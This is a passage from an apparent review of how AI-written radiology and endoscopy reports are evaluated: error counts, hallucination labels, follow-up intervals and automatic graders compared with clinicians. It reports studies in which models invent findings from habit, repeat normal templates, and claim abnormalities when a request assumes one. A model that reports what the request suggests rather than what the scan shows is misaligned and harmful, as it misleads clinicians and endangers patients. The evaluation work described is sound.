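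The models differed much more in how many unsupported claims they made than in how many findings they missed. On Merlin-CT, all but one model missed between 4.6 and 5.4 significant findings per report. Unsupported significant claims ranged from 0.4 to 3.2 per report across the four datasets, and these differences largely determined the ranking.

Unfamiliar data explains some of the poor results. CTRG-Chest was hard for every model because its reports are machine-translated and its images have reduced contrast information. But 14 of the runs used models trained on data from the same collection as the test data, and 11 of those were still worse than the template. The two HoloCT models were trained on 315 of the 399 AMOS-MM test cases, yet they made over one more error per report than the template.

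Chest X-ray models did better, beating the template in six of 30 runs. The best recovered 49% of significant findings on MIMIC-CXR and 60% on IU-Xray.

The 13 CT models were specialised or medical models, many of them small. The audit is good evidence about the published models that wrote CT reports at that time, but it did not test the leading general models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

### Could errors in the references change the result?

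An unsupported claim may be a real finding that the radiologist left out. RadMatch therefore calculates how many such claims would have to be excused for the best model on each dataset to match the template.

On AMOS-MM, NV-Reason-CT made 0.38 more errors per report than the template and 0.55 unsupported significant claims:

0.38 / 0.55 = 0.69

So 69% of its unsupported claims would have to stop counting as errors. The figure was 43% on CTRG-Chest and 3% on Merlin-CT, where the best model was already level.

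These figures halve if the claims were true findings, because the template would then have missed them as well. About 35% would be enough on AMOS-MM and about 22% on CTRG-Chest. The CTRG-Chest figure is plausible. In the chest X-rays that Kobayashi and colleagues had read again, a condition the report didn't mention was present 7% to 20% of the time, and a finding that a model has claimed is presumably more likely to be there than one picked at random. Radiologists would have to re-read a sample of the disputed scans to determine how many of the claims were true.

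Reference errors could therefore change the result for the best models, but are unlikely to change it for the weak ones. Seven of the 41 runs missed at least as many significant findings as the template, so they would do no better than the template even if invented findings were not penalized.

The results also depend on the weights. If an unsupported claim counts half as much as a missed finding, seven runs beat the template instead of two, and if it counts a quarter as much, 13 do. A hospital where radiologists check every draft might reasonably give unsupported claims less weight. If models without earlier scans lose no marks for leaving out changes over time, the only difference is that nnFoundationViT beats the template on Merlin-CT.

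### Claims made from habit

Some unsupported claims have nothing to do with the scan. Merlin reported a removed uterus in 84% of all studies in Merlin-CT, and about as often in the men. On AMOS-MM, it did so in 76% of the studies with a prostate. On both datasets, surgical removals made up over 90% of Merlin's significant claims that the reference did not support.

Most habits are harder to spot than this one because the claim is plausible for any patient. An evaluator can detect them by comparing how often a model claims a finding when the reference report includes it and when it doesn't. If the model ignores the image, the two rates will be about the same. These are the RadMatch researchers' figures for CT-RATE.

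| Model | Finding | Claimed when in the reference | Claimed when not in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT-CHAT | Atelectasis | 57% | 49% |
| CT-CHAT | Emphysema | 65% | 58% |
| CT-CHAT | Nodules | 64% | 60% |
| NV-Reason-CT | Atelectasis | 47% | 11% |

CT-CHAT found more of the atelectasis than NV-Reason-CT, but largely because it claimed atelectasis in about half of all patients.

Models can also default to calling scans normal. In *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?*, Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues tested four chest CT models in May 2026. CT-CHAT wrote the same normal report for 28.9% of the test scans, while the radiologists' most repeated report covered 0.8%. The four models found 19% to 30% of the most common abnormalities but at most 9% of the rarest. Counting identical reports takes minutes and needs no clinician, so it is worth doing before any grading starts.

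CT-CHAT over-reported common findings in one study and under-reported them in the other, although both used the same dataset. The researchers may have used different model versions, prompts or settings. CT-CHAT's results are hard to interpret without those details.

#### When the request suggests the answer

The wording of the request can also lead a model to report disease that isn't there. In November 2026, Zhao and colleagues gave 320 brain scans that radiologists had reported as normal to Neuro-VL and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The table shows how often each model avoided claiming a significant abnormality.

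| Request | Neuro-VL | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 96.1% | 87.7% |
| Assumes there is an abnormality | 95.6% | 64.1% |
| Assumes an abnormality in a named place | 97.3% | 51.4% |

A suggestive history had a smaller effect. When the request was neutral but came with one of three kinds of misleading background, GPT-5.4 avoided false claims in 73% to 89% of the normal scans. In one case, given a history of fever, it reported an apparent collection of pus on a normal MRI.

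Nearly every indication suggests a diagnosis, so a model that writes "diverticulitis" after reading "Diverticulitis?" may have detected it in the images or may just be repeating the indication. To tell which, evaluators can include normal scans with worrying indications, or run the same scan with two different indications and check whether the reported findings change.

Neuro-VL had an advantage in this test because its developers had trained it on examples of correcting false assumptions. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and OpenAI's newer GPT-6 models may behave differently.

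### What clinicians found

*Can AI write reports like a radiologist?*, the lumbar spine MRI study from February 2026, tested how well ChatGPT-4o writes reports from text, without any MRI scans. The researchers made up clinical scenarios and gave the model the clinical details and findings, from which it wrote 21 reports. The readers, who saw no images either, compared these with 104 reports by five radiologists. They scored each part of a report from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written it. The table gives the median scores.

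| Reader | Findings: ChatGPT-4o | Findings: radiologists | Impression: ChatGPT-4o | Impression: radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board-certified radiologist | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Resident 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Resident 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

All three readers preferred the radiologists' reports, and only Resident 2 thought the model's impressions were nearly as good as the radiologists'.

Recognising the model's style doesn't seem to explain the low scores. Resident 1 did worse than chance at guessing which reports came from a model, picking three of ChatGPT-4o's 21 reports and 25 of the radiologists' 104, but still scored the model's reports much lower. The team had checked the model's reports and found no false statements, so the readers were probably objecting to missing detail. Some of that detail may have been missing from the scenarios, since the model's reports and the radiologists'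 reports described different patients. The study shows that an older model wrote less detailed reports than radiologists do, but it can't show how well any model reads an MRI.

Scoring accuracy and language separately can change which model ranks first. In *Revisiting LLM Adaptation for 3D CT Report Generation* (June 2026), Sharma, Bejar and colleagues (not the team that tested MAIRA-X) had two clinicians grade 100 randomly chosen chest CT reports in a double-blind study. The clinicians gave each report a score from 1 to 5 for clinical accuracy, which covered missed and invented findings, location and the effect on treatment. They gave another for language, which covered repetition, unfinished sentences and stray symbols.

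The baseline model scored highest for language, but the clinicians noticed that it often just described a normal scan. The new model's clinical score was 9.8% higher than the baseline's, which is a modest gain. If the baseline had averaged 3 out of 5, the new model would have averaged about 3.3. A single overall rating might have hidden this gain or ranked the more fluent baseline higher.

Lin and colleagues found a clearer difference in July 2026. Four residents rated the reports from 0 (best) to 4 (worst), and their average ratings were at most 1.17 for the new system but between 1.30 and 1.91 for the simpler version. Agreement between residents, measured by Gwet's AC1, ranged from 0.66 to 0.95. The residents graded against the original report, so they could not credit a model for a correct finding that the radiologist had missed.

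### Telling a failure to see from a failure to write

If a report leaves out a kidney mass, the model may not have detected the mass, or it may have detected it and written a stock sentence calling the kidney normal anyway. The report looks the same in both cases, but the two errors need different fixes. There are three practical ways to find out which happened.

#### Give the model the findings

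In August 2026, Sun and colleagues trained the same model to write brain MRI reports with different information in its prompt. They scored 130 reports by how well the medical terms matched the reference, where 1 is a perfect match.

| What the model received | Score |
|---|---|
| Three slices | 0.644 |
| Three slices and facts from a separate program that read the whole scan | 0.775 |
| Three slices and the true facts | 0.879 |

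More accurate facts improved the reports a great deal, while switching between five language models changed the score by at most 0.015. The main weakness was therefore in interpreting the images. In one case, the model placed a tumour in the left frontal lobe instead of the right and named the wrong type of tumour. It got both right when given the facts from the separate program.

Writing explains only part of the remaining gap from 0.879 to 1. For strokes, even the true facts gave a score of only 0.782, probably because those facts were too coarse to support a full report.

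#### Test the image reader separately

Most of these models have an image encoder, which turns the scan into numbers, and another part that turns the numbers into text. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues attached a simple classifier to three image encoders and measured how well it detected 18 chest abnormalities. They then measured how many of those abnormalities appeared in the written report. The scores are macro F1, which balances missed and false findings and is averaged over the 18 abnormalities.

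| What was scored | With CT-CLIP | With Curia | With HLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0.385 | 0.464 | 0.512 |
| Report by an ordinary model | 0.189 | 0.184 | 0.193 |
| Report by CLarGen | 0.342 | 0.431 | 0.486 |

The image readers improved, but the ordinary model's reports did not, because they omitted abnormalities that its image reader had detected. CLarGen, the researchers' system, gives the language model an explicit list of the detected abnormalities, and most of them appeared in the reports.

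CLarGen still makes many false claims. Averaged over the 18 abnormalities, only about 40% of its positive claims matched the reference, so it could easily score worse than a normal template on a plain error count.

Lin and colleagues found the opposite pattern. On 82 scans from an outside hospital, their system scored clearly higher than the simpler version on text similarity but was hardly better at detecting abnormalities.

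#### Ask a narrow question

An evaluator can also ask the model directly whether there is a mass in the left kidney. The evaluator should ask about the right kidney and about healthy patients too, and the question has to be neutral because a diagnosis suggested in the request can change the answer. In Zhao and colleagues' test on 246 brain MRIs with a tumour or stroke, GPT-5.4's answer fitted the true diagnosis in 99.6% of cases when the request contained the correct diagnosis, but in 44.5% when it contained a wrong one.

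Simple accuracy can also mislead here. Sun and colleagues' main model answered 69.3% of yes-or-no questions correctly, but answering "no" every time would have scored 65.5%.

Recent general models do well on some purely visual questions. *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning* (2026) tested models in October 2026 on whether two brain images of the same patient lined up. On pairs of MRI sequences, GPT-6 Astra was right 91.3% of the time without any examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro 90.0% and Claude Fable 5.1 76.3%. MedGemma 1.5, a small medical model, scored 50.0%. All three general models improved when they first saw one aligned and one misaligned pair, and GPT-6 Astra reached 96.3%.

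Lining up two images requires accurate visual perception but no knowledge of disease. *NeuroVLM-Bench* (2026) tested an earlier generation of models in March 2026 and found that they differed far less in recognising the type of scan than in making a diagnosis. Zhao and colleagues compared GPT-5.4 with Neuro-VL, which has only 8 billion parameters in its language model but was trained on nearly a million brain scans. Neuro-VL averaged 15.9 percentage points higher on questions about the location, appearance and cause of abnormalities. When whole reports were compared, an automatic grader preferred Neuro-VL's version 2.4 times as often as GPT-5.4's. The researchers did not include a normal template, so these results do not show whether either model would beat one.

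## Grading endoscopy reports

A hospital keeps the whole CT or MRI scan, so a second radiologist can reread it to check the report. Endoscopy leaves less to check the report against, because hospitals do not routinely keep the video. The endoscopist examines the patient, decides what to photograph and treat, and writes the report afterwards. At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, where Kaklamanos and colleagues trained their report-writing model, doctors save still images of landmarks and abnormalities during the procedure. They then label the images using drop-down menus and optional free text, and complete the findings section in the same program.

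### What a report contains

This fictional colonoscopy report has the main parts that reporting standards ask for.

> Indication: 62-year-old man with blood found on a stool test.  
> Extent: Caecum reached, confirmed by the appendix opening and the ileocaecal valve. Bowel clean.  
> Findings: 12 mm sessile polyp (Paris 0-Is) in the sigmoid colon. Otherwise normal.  
> Actions: Polyp removed in one piece with a snare and sent to the laboratory.  
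> Impression: Single sigmoid polyp, probably an adenoma.  
> Follow-up: To be decided after the laboratory result.

The caecum is the far end of the large bowel, and the two landmarks show that the endoscopist reached it. "Sessile" means without a stalk, and 0-Is is the code for that shape in the Paris classification, a standard way of describing lesions. An adenoma is a benign growth that can turn into cancer.

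Some of the shortest statements matter most. If the endoscopist had got only halfway through the bowel, "otherwise normal" would describe only that half, and a cancer further up could go unnoticed. "In one piece" affects follow-up, because the US, European and UK guidelines compared in *Navigating the Terrain of Post‐Polypectomy Surveillance* recommend another examination within six months after a doctor removes an adenoma larger than 20 mm in pieces.

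### Why the grading rules have to differ

A grader who has only the still images can check the polyp's shape, but not the extent of the examination, the polyp's removal or the claim that the bowel was "otherwise normal". The choice of images also reveals part of the answer, because an endoscopist who photographs a patch of bowel has usually seen something there.

The original report is an imperfect reference too. In one of Kaklamanos and colleagues' cases, the physician recorded grade A inflammation of the gullet and a small hiatal hernia. The model added that the inflammation was in the lower third and that the hernia was a sliding one. The researchers count both details as improvements, but a grader with only the physician's report could not tell whether they were true. The study also excluded procedures with more than 12 stills, which were probably more complicated, so the test may have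 been easier than ordinary practice.

The laboratory result can arrive days after the endoscopy report. If it shows that the polyp is not an adenoma, "probably an adenoma" was still a reasonable impression at the time. *Postcolonoscopy Followup Recommendations*, a 2014 study, found that follow-up advice based only on the number and size of polyps was accurate in 86% of patients. An evaluator should therefore grade the first report on what the endoscopist could know when writing it, and grade any updated diagnosis separately against the laboratory report.

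### GI-Bench and the trouble with a total score

Zhu and colleagues published GI-Bench in January 2026. They collected 50 images of each of 20 lesion types from one Shanghai hospital and kept the 947 images that none of the 12 models refused to answer questions about. For each image, the models named the part of the gut, drew a box around the lesion, chose a diagnosis from a list, described the findings and gave follow-up advice.

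Three junior endoscopists with less than five years of independent practice and three trainees who had never written an endoscopy report did the same for 60 of the images. Three experienced endoscopists and GPT-5 scored the written answers from 1 to 5 on five criteria, and the total is the average across the criteria. These are the scores for describing findings.

| Writer | Language | Use of image evidence | Factual accuracy | Actionability | Safety | Total |
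|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.08 | 2.43 | 1.87 | 1.92 | 2.48 | 2.56 |
| GPT-5 | 3.98 | 2.07 | 1.60 | 1.90 | 2.53 | 2.42 |
| Lingshu-32B | 4.47 | 1.65 | 1.15 | 1.40 | 1.37 | 2.01 |
| One junior endoscopist | 2.15 | 1.08 | 3.23 | 1.08 | 1.77 | 1.86 |
| Average of three juniors | 3.35 | 1.88 | 2.94 | 1.69 | 2.34 | 2.44 |
| Average of three trainees | 3.54 | 2.11 | 2.29 | 1.74 | 2.18 | 2.37 |

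Most models scored about 4 for language, but none scored above 1.9 for factual accuracy, and the lowest scored 1.1. On the accuracy scale, 1 means a severe error, such as the wrong site or type of lesion, and 3 means generally correct.

The junior endoscopist in the fourth row had the highest factual accuracy of all 18 participants but the lowest total, so anyone choosing by total score would reject the most accurate writer. Gemini 3 Pro leads the average junior only because of its language score. Without that criterion, Gemini 3 Pro would average 2.18 and the juniors 2.22. Actionability is also an odd criterion here, because participants were asked for a description in this question and for advice in a separate one.

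The models were much better at choosing a diagnosis from a list than at describing the images. Gemini 3 Pro chose correctly for 67% of the 60 images, compared with 51% for the trainees and 74% for the juniors. Zhu and colleagues attribute the poor descriptions to overinterpretation, in which a model adds blood vessel patterns or surface textures that the image doesn't show. The prompt may also have contributed. Its example described a polyp of 0.8 × 0.8 cm, which could have encouraged models to state sizes even though they had no scale for measuring them.

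On follow-up advice, Gemini 3 Pro's total score was 2.87, well above the trainees' 2.13 and the juniors' 1.95. The trainees outscored more experienced doctors, which suggests that the scale rewarded fuller answers. Zhu and colleagues noticed that models often listed every possible treatment. A grader could discourage this by asking for one next step and a date.

The scores are hard to verify. According to a caption in the supplement, GPT-5 scored the findings, and it was also one of the models being evaluated. GPT-5's scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.91 with the experts' consensus, but that figure pools all five criteria. Two graders who both give high marks for language and low marks for facts will agree well on the pooled scores, even if they disagree about individual descriptions. The correlation was 0.76 for use of image evidence alone. Zhu and colleagues do not report how closely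 the three experts agreed.

Multiple-choice tests avoid having to score prose, but their answer keys can be disputed too. In *EndoBench* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), two clinicians averaged 74% on 255 questions, while the best model scored 50% on the full set of 6,832. On questions about lesion severity, the clinicians matched the key only 47% of the time. That suggests clinicians may dispute the key, but there were at most 15 such questions, too few to measure how often.

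### Marking hallucinations sentence by sentence

In *Hallucination-Aware Multimodal Benchmark for Gastrointestinal Image Analysis with Large Vision-Language Models*, Khanal, Pokhrel and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o describe 1,816 endoscopy images, guided by 12 questions on topics such as polyps, bleeding and instruments. Four gastroenterologists marked a sentence as hallucinated if any part of it was inconsistent with the image, then corrected the hallucinated sentences.

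| GPT-4o's description | Share |
|---|---|
| Every sentence correct | 30.4% |
| Some sentences wrong | 67.8% |
| Every sentence wrong | 1.7% |

This definition of hallucination is broad. A wrong colour counts as much as an invented tumour, and one wrong word makes the whole sentence a hallucination. The labels also can't capture omissions from a description.

The corrected descriptions were used as the references, so word overlap is misleading for the same reason as with the edited impressions from San Francisco. GPT-4o scored 0.87 on ROUGE-L even though about 70% of its descriptions contained an error.

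The same problem affects the comparison of training methods. The researchers trained one version of a small model, LLaVA, to write the corrected description directly and another to find and correct GPT-4o's errors. The second version scored higher on ROUGE-L (0.89, compared with 0.54), probably because it kept most of GPT-4o's wording.

An expert saw much less difference when rating 30 descriptions from each version, from 1 to 5, for similarity to the reference and for clinical quality. The average ratings were 1.90 for the untrained model, 3.24 for the first trained version and 3.36 for the second.

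To test the expert's consistency, the researchers secretly inserted one extra description five times. The ratings it received had a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 11.4%. For a description rated about 3.3, that is:

0.114 × 3.3 ≈ 0.38 points

If the expert's scores varied this much on every description, that inconsistency alone would give the difference between two averages of 30 scores a standard error of about 0.10. The 0.12 gap between the trained versions is therefore too small to mean much, but the gain over the untrained model is clear.

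Repeating an item adds almost no work, and other evaluators should do it too, preferably with several different items so that the expert is less likely to recognise them. But it measures only whether one expert is consistent, and a second expert could be just as consistent while rating every description a point lower.

### Ways to score a polyp report

Polyp reports suit exact checks because size and shape have standard formats. In *From Generalist to Specialist*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models give a polyp's diameter, Paris type and description in separate fields. The table shows results on 411 test images for models given no specialist examples and for their own system, which retrieves similar past cases.

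| Model | Average size error | Same side of 1 cm as the reference | Exact Paris type | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.7 mm | 67.9% | 30.4% | 0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.9 mm | 65.7% | 35.8% | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.1 mm | 74.2% | 44.5% | 0.69 |
| Yang and colleagues' system | 2.0 mm | 87.8% | 69.8% | 0.86 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash got the Paris type wrong more often than right, yet its ROUGE-L score looks respectable, partly because the researchers converted every answer into sentences with the same fixed wording before scoring, so some words matched regardless of the answer.

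Exact checks depend on the reference being right. Some reference sizes may be wrong too, because experts added them to images from public collections, and a single still usually has no scale. GPT-5.5 sometimes left the size unspecified, which is more sensible than guessing but less useful to the doctor. It's best to count such answers separately from wrong sizes.

Asking experts whether a report is acceptable is a looser test. Yang and colleagues describe an earlier system, Report-Angel, for which experts judged whether each report was clinically acceptable and how coherent, complete and accurate it was. Experts can notice a misleading description that scoring individual fields would miss. But the evaluation did not score size or Paris type separately, so an expert could accept a fluent report with a wrong measurement.

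*EndoCogniAgent* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini as a judge, without access to the image. The judge compared each answer with a reference and scored it from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as acceptable. Its instructions were to treat the reference as the truth and penalise only hallucinations that contradicted it. If an answer added a bleeding ulcer that the reference neither mentioned nor ruled out, these instructions gave no reason to deduct marks.

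The references were weak as well. Another model, Qwen-VL-Plus, wrote five versions of each one, and a program chose one from the largest group of similar versions, so a mistake that Qwen-VL-Plus made repeatedly could end up in the reference. Two clinicians reviewed only a subset of the benchmark.

To test the judge, three endoscopists rated 300 answers from three models.

| Model | Endoscopists' acceptance rate | Judge's acceptance rate |
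|---|---|---|
| EndoCogniAgent | 71% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 60% |
| ColonGPT | 32% | 42% |

The judge ranked the models in the same order as the endoscopists did but accepted too many answers from the two weaker ones. On individual answers, it matched the endoscopists' consensus 70.7% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance at these acceptance rates. It is much better suited to ranking models that differ this widely than to deciding whether a particular report is acceptable.

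Of the endoscopy studies in this section that graded written descriptions, this is the only one to report how closely clinicians agreed. The senior endoscopist and each junior one made the same decision on 72.8% of answers on average, with a kappa of 0.44. The average of all three endoscopists' scores had a reliability of 0.73, which implies only about 0.48 for a single endoscopist. One study of 300 answers is limited evidence, and because the answers describe still images, it doesn't show how closely endoscopists would agree about a report of a whole procedure.

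### How a size error changes the follow-up

Suppose the laboratory confirms that the 12 mm polyp in the example is an adenoma without high-risk features, but a candidate report gives its size as 8 mm. The 2020 guidelines, which are still in use, recommend the following:

| Situation | Follow-up at 12 mm | Follow-up at 8 mm |
|---|---|---|
| US guideline | 3 years | 7 to 10 years |
| European guideline | 3 years | Return to routine screening, or 10 years |
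| UK guideline | No surveillance | No surveillance |
| UK guideline, if there is also a second, small adenoma | 3 years | No surveillance |

Under the US guideline, the error delays the next colonoscopy by four to seven years. In the UK, one large adenoma alone does not qualify a patient for surveillance. Zecevic, De Martino and colleagues (2026) explain in *Improving Postpolypectomy Surveillance Decisions Using an Automated Analysis* that the patient needs at least two premalignant polyps, one of them advanced, or at least five premalignant polyps. The same error can therefore be significant in one country but not in another.

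If the laboratory finds high-grade dysplasia (very abnormal cells) in the adenoma, the size error also has no effect on the US follow-up interval, which is three years at either size.

This example is realistic. In one case from Yang and colleagues, the reference size was 13 mm, but all four commercial models they tested gave sizes between 5 and 8 mm.

A size check should account for the 10 mm limit. An earlier polyp-reporting system, SAM-ColonPolypGen, counted a size as correct if it was within 1 mm of the reference. The table compares that rule with one that checks whether the reported and reference sizes fall on the same side of the limit. Exactly 10 mm belongs to the upper group, as in the guidelines.

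| Reference | Candidate | Within 1 mm | Same side of 10 mm | US follow-up for one low-risk adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 mm | 10 mm | Yes | No | Changes |
| 12 mm | 18 mm | No | Yes | Stays the same |
| 12 mm | 8 mm | No | No | Changes |

Neither check is enough alone, because the first misses a small error that changes the patient's care and the second misses an error of 6 mm. Endoscopists can't reliably tell 9 mm from 10 mm by eye, so an evaluator might mark reference sizes close to the limit as uncertain. The endoscopist and the laboratory may also give different sizes, partly because tissue shrinks in preservative, so Zecevic and colleagues prefer the endoscopist's measurement.

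### Deriving follow-up from the reports

Most studies of language models on endoscopy reports test whether the model can give the correct follow-up interval, and there is much less evidence on how well models summarise the reports. An interval is easier to grade because a guideline determines the answer. The interval in the original report is a poor reference answer, since doctors often depart from the guidelines. Zecevic and colleagues cite UK studies in which compliance ranged from 66% to 87%. *Adherence to 2020 US Multi-Society Task Force Guidelines for Post-Polypectomy Surveillance* cites earlier research that found overuse of surveillance in 26% of patients with low-risk adenomas.

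Early models did badly at recommending intervals between colonoscopies. In *Comparing ChatGPT3.5 and Bard recommendations for colonoscopy intervals*, GPT-3.5 agreed with a panel of endoscopists on 60.4% of 549 colonoscopies, and Google's Bard agreed with the panel on 50.0%. By 2026, GPT-4o had averaged 94.6% accuracy in a study of 1,000 cases described by Zecevic and colleagues, though it was less accurate when patients had four or more polyps.

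Zecevic and colleagues used Microsoft's Phi-4 model to extract facts from the colonoscopy and laboratory reports, and a separate program to work out the surveillance interval from those facts under the UK guideline. A grader can then see whether a wrong interval came from a misread report or a misapplied rule. The model extracted the site and diagnosis correctly for 98% of specimens, the endoscopist's size measurement for 94%, and details of polyps left in place for 90%.

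The system's final recommendation was correct for 96 of 100 procedures at a London hospital trust and 93 of 100 at a second trust near Birmingham. A program that always recommended no follow-up would have been correct for 63% and 50%, respectively. The harder cases were less common. In London, nine patients needed a colonoscopy in three years. The system identified all nine but also recommended this follow-up for three patients who did not need it.

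Three clinical experts agreed on the London answer key, but the paper doesn't report how often they disagreed before that. One gastroenterologist wrote the key for the second trust. *The Application of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology* describes an earlier study that found close agreement (kappa 0.84) between two endoscopists and the guidelines on ChatGPT's advice. That study had only 20 scenarios, and applying a written rule leaves less room for disagreement than judging a description.

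A follow-up interval can be correct based on the report but still wrong for the patient. Zecevic and colleagues had a gastroenterologist review the full records of 127 patients. In 32 of them, other information, such as a history of bowel cancer, meant the usual polyp rules did not apply. Among the other 95, the system matched the gastroenterologist's interval in 88, and the hospital's bookings matched it in 75. A grader who sees only the two reports can check whether a model applied the guideline correctly, but needs the patient's record to know whether it was the right guideline.

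## Using automatic graders and testing them against clinicians

A developer may want to grade thousands of reports every time a model changes, and clinicians don't have time for that. Automatic graders can do it overnight, but their scores are useful only if they agree with clinicians' judgement on the kind of report being graded.

### How the main graders work

The older clinical graders extract facts from the reference report and the candidate report and compare them. CheXbert marks each of 14 common chest conditions as present or absent in each report, and the grader uses these labels to calculate an F1 score, which balances missed and false conditions. If the reference describes a left pleural effusion and the candidate describes a right one, both receive the label "pleural effusion", so the error doesn't lower the score. CheXbert also has no label for a kidney mass, so it ignores any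 mention of one.

RadGraph turns each report into a network of anatomical terms, observations and the relations between them. RadGraph-F1 measures how much the candidate report's network overlaps with the reference report's. It can detect a finding placed on the wrong side, but it weights every term equally. In *GREEN*, Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024) give an example where the reference is "pleural effusion present" and a candidate that denies the effusion still scores 0.5.

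*RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes RadCliQ as a linear combination of simpler scores, fitted to radiologists' error counts. These scores include BLEU, CheXbert, RadGraph and BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of words so that synonyms count as similar. On chest X-ray reports, RadCliQ correlates with radiologists' error counts better than most of its inputs do, but a poor score doesn't show which error caused it. It also transfers badly to the CT reports in MetricEval-BodyCT, where its correlation with radiologists' counts of significant errors was only 0.04.

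Newer graders have a language model read both reports. GREEN lists errors in ReXVal's six categories, marks each as significant or not, counts the matched findings, and uses a formula to turn the counts into a score. Ostmeier and colleagues had GPT-4 grade 100,000 pairs of reports and trained a model with about 7 billion parameters to imitate its grading, so that hospitals can grade reports without sending them to an outside company.

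VERT, which Bologna and colleagues introduced in 2026, has the language model produce the same counts and also assign an overall score. Giving the model a formula for the score mostly lowered the correlation with radiologists' error counts. With GPT-4.1 mini on chest X-ray reports, the correlation was 0.37 for VERT and 0.08 for the version with a formula.

### RadMatch on one pair of reports

RadMatch divides the work into three stages. *RadMatch* illustrates them with an examination whose indication is to rule out pulmonary embolism.

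In the first stage, a language model reads each report separately and splits it into single findings. It labels each finding as normal or abnormal and records its side, any change over time, any measurements and the urgency tier. For example, the candidate's "small right and moderate left pleural effusions" becomes two findings.

In the second stage, the model matches findings that concern the same thing, even if they contradict each other. The reference has one finding of effusions on both sides, which matches both of the candidate's effusions. An ordinary program then checks that every finding is either in a match or on the unmatched list. If one is missing, the model repeats the matching.

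In the third stage, fixed rules compare the side of each finding and whether it is normal, and partly compare measurements and changes over time. The language model judges the rest, such as severity and diagnosis. Each match or unmatched finding then receives one of the five verdicts described in the section on classifying errors.

| Reference | Candidate | Verdict | Tier | Significant error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
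| No pulmonary embolism | Not mentioned | Missing | Critical | Yes |
| Moderate pulmonary oedema | No pulmonary oedema | Incorrect | Urgent | Yes |
| Not mentioned | Right middle lobe pneumonia | Spurious | Urgent | Yes |
| Moderate effusions on both sides | Small right and moderate left effusions | Partial | Notable | No |
| Mild cardiomegaly | Mild cardiomegaly | Correct | Notable | No |
| Stable wear of the thoracic spine | Worsening wear | Incorrect | Routine | No |

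The candidate has three significant errors. The worsening spine is a fourth error, but it counts only towards the total error count because spinal wear is in the routine tier.

### What the test sets asked clinicians to do

Researchers test a grader by comparing its scores with clinicians' judgements of the same reports. Five test sets appear most often in recent work.

| Test set | Reports | Clinicians' task |
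|---|---|---|
| ReXVal | 200 candidates for 50 chest X-rays | Six radiologists counted significant and insignificant errors in six categories |
| RadEval | 624 candidates for 208 chest X-ray studies | Radiologists did the same, with a seventh category for poor writing |
| RaTE-Eval | 1,856 candidates, 444 of them for testing, from nine types of imaging | Experts gave each candidate one score from 0 to 5 |
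| RadPref | 200 candidates for 100 chest X-ray reports | Three chest radiologists rated each candidate from 1 to 5 and listed its errors |
| MetricEval-BodyCT | 300 candidates for 100 CT reports | Two of four radiologists listed each candidate's errors and ranked the candidates |

The origin of the candidate reports also matters. ReXVal's are real reports about other patients, each chosen because it scored highly against the reference on one of four automatic graders, so their errors may differ from those in a model's reports. RadEval's come from three report-writing models, so it is a more realistic test. None of the five sets contains endoscopy reports.

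Developers often test a grader on a set they built themselves. Baharoon and colleagues, who developed CRIMSON, wrote a set of 30 difficult comparisons called RadJudge, and three radiologists agreed on the right order for each. CRIMSON got all 30 right, and GREEN came second with ten. But the cases test the principles behind CRIMSON, such as ignoring normal findings and adjusting for age, so the result shows that CRIMSON works as intended but is weaker evidence of how well it grades ordinary reports.

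### Why studies disagree about the best grader

Baharoon and colleagues compared CRIMSON's scores with radiologists' counts of significant errors in four groups of 50 candidate reports from ReXVal. CRIMSON agreed well with the radiologists, with a Kendall's tau of 0.61 to 0.71, but GREEN's tau was 0.62 to 0.70 on the same reports and was higher than CRIMSON's in two of the four groups.

Bologna and colleagues got a less favourable result for CRIMSON on two other sets. These are their results with GPT-4.1 mini as the language model behind every grader.

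| Grader | RadEval (error counts) | RaTE-Eval (scores from 0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| CRIMSON | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| GREEN | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| VERT | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Plain error count from GREEN's prompt | 0.56 | 0.20 |

CRIMSON's developers wrote its rules for chest X-rays, which could explain its low score on RaTE-Eval but not its result on RadEval, which contains only chest X-rays. The choice of language model doesn't explain the RadEval result either. *RadMatch* reports a correlation of 0.23 on RadEval with CRIMSON running on GPT-5.2, the model Baharoon and colleagues designed it to use.

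However, GREEN scored only 0.19 in the same comparison. The RadMatch researchers used the small model that GREEN's developers released, whereas Bologna and colleagues gave GREEN's instructions to larger models. The two studies also used different parts of RadEval. GREEN's lead over CRIMSON therefore seems to depend on which version of GREEN is used, and published GREEN results are hard to interpret without knowing the version.

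The largest difference in the table is between the two ways of using GREEN's output. The plain count works best where radiologists counted errors and worst where they gave an overall score. A count ignores how much of the report is correct, which an overall score presumably reflects. Before comparing graders, an evaluator should therefore decide whether the grader has to reproduce radiologists' error counts or their overall scores.

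Ostmeier and colleagues tested whether GREEN, an automatic grader, could pick the report radiologists prefer. They used pairs of chest X-ray reports for which two radiologists had agreed on a favourite. GREEN's choice matched theirs 62% of the time, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 49% to 75%, so the result could be due to chance.

### RadMatch against a single prompt

*RadMatch* reports higher agreement with radiologists than earlier published graders on all four sets it used. The researchers also tried a much simpler method, in which they gave the same language model, Gemma 4 31B, both reports and asked it in a single prompt for the number of significant errors.

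| Test set and errors counted | RadMatch | Best earlier grader | Single prompt | Between radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVal, all | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| RadEval, significant | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.56 | Not given |
| RadPref, all | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
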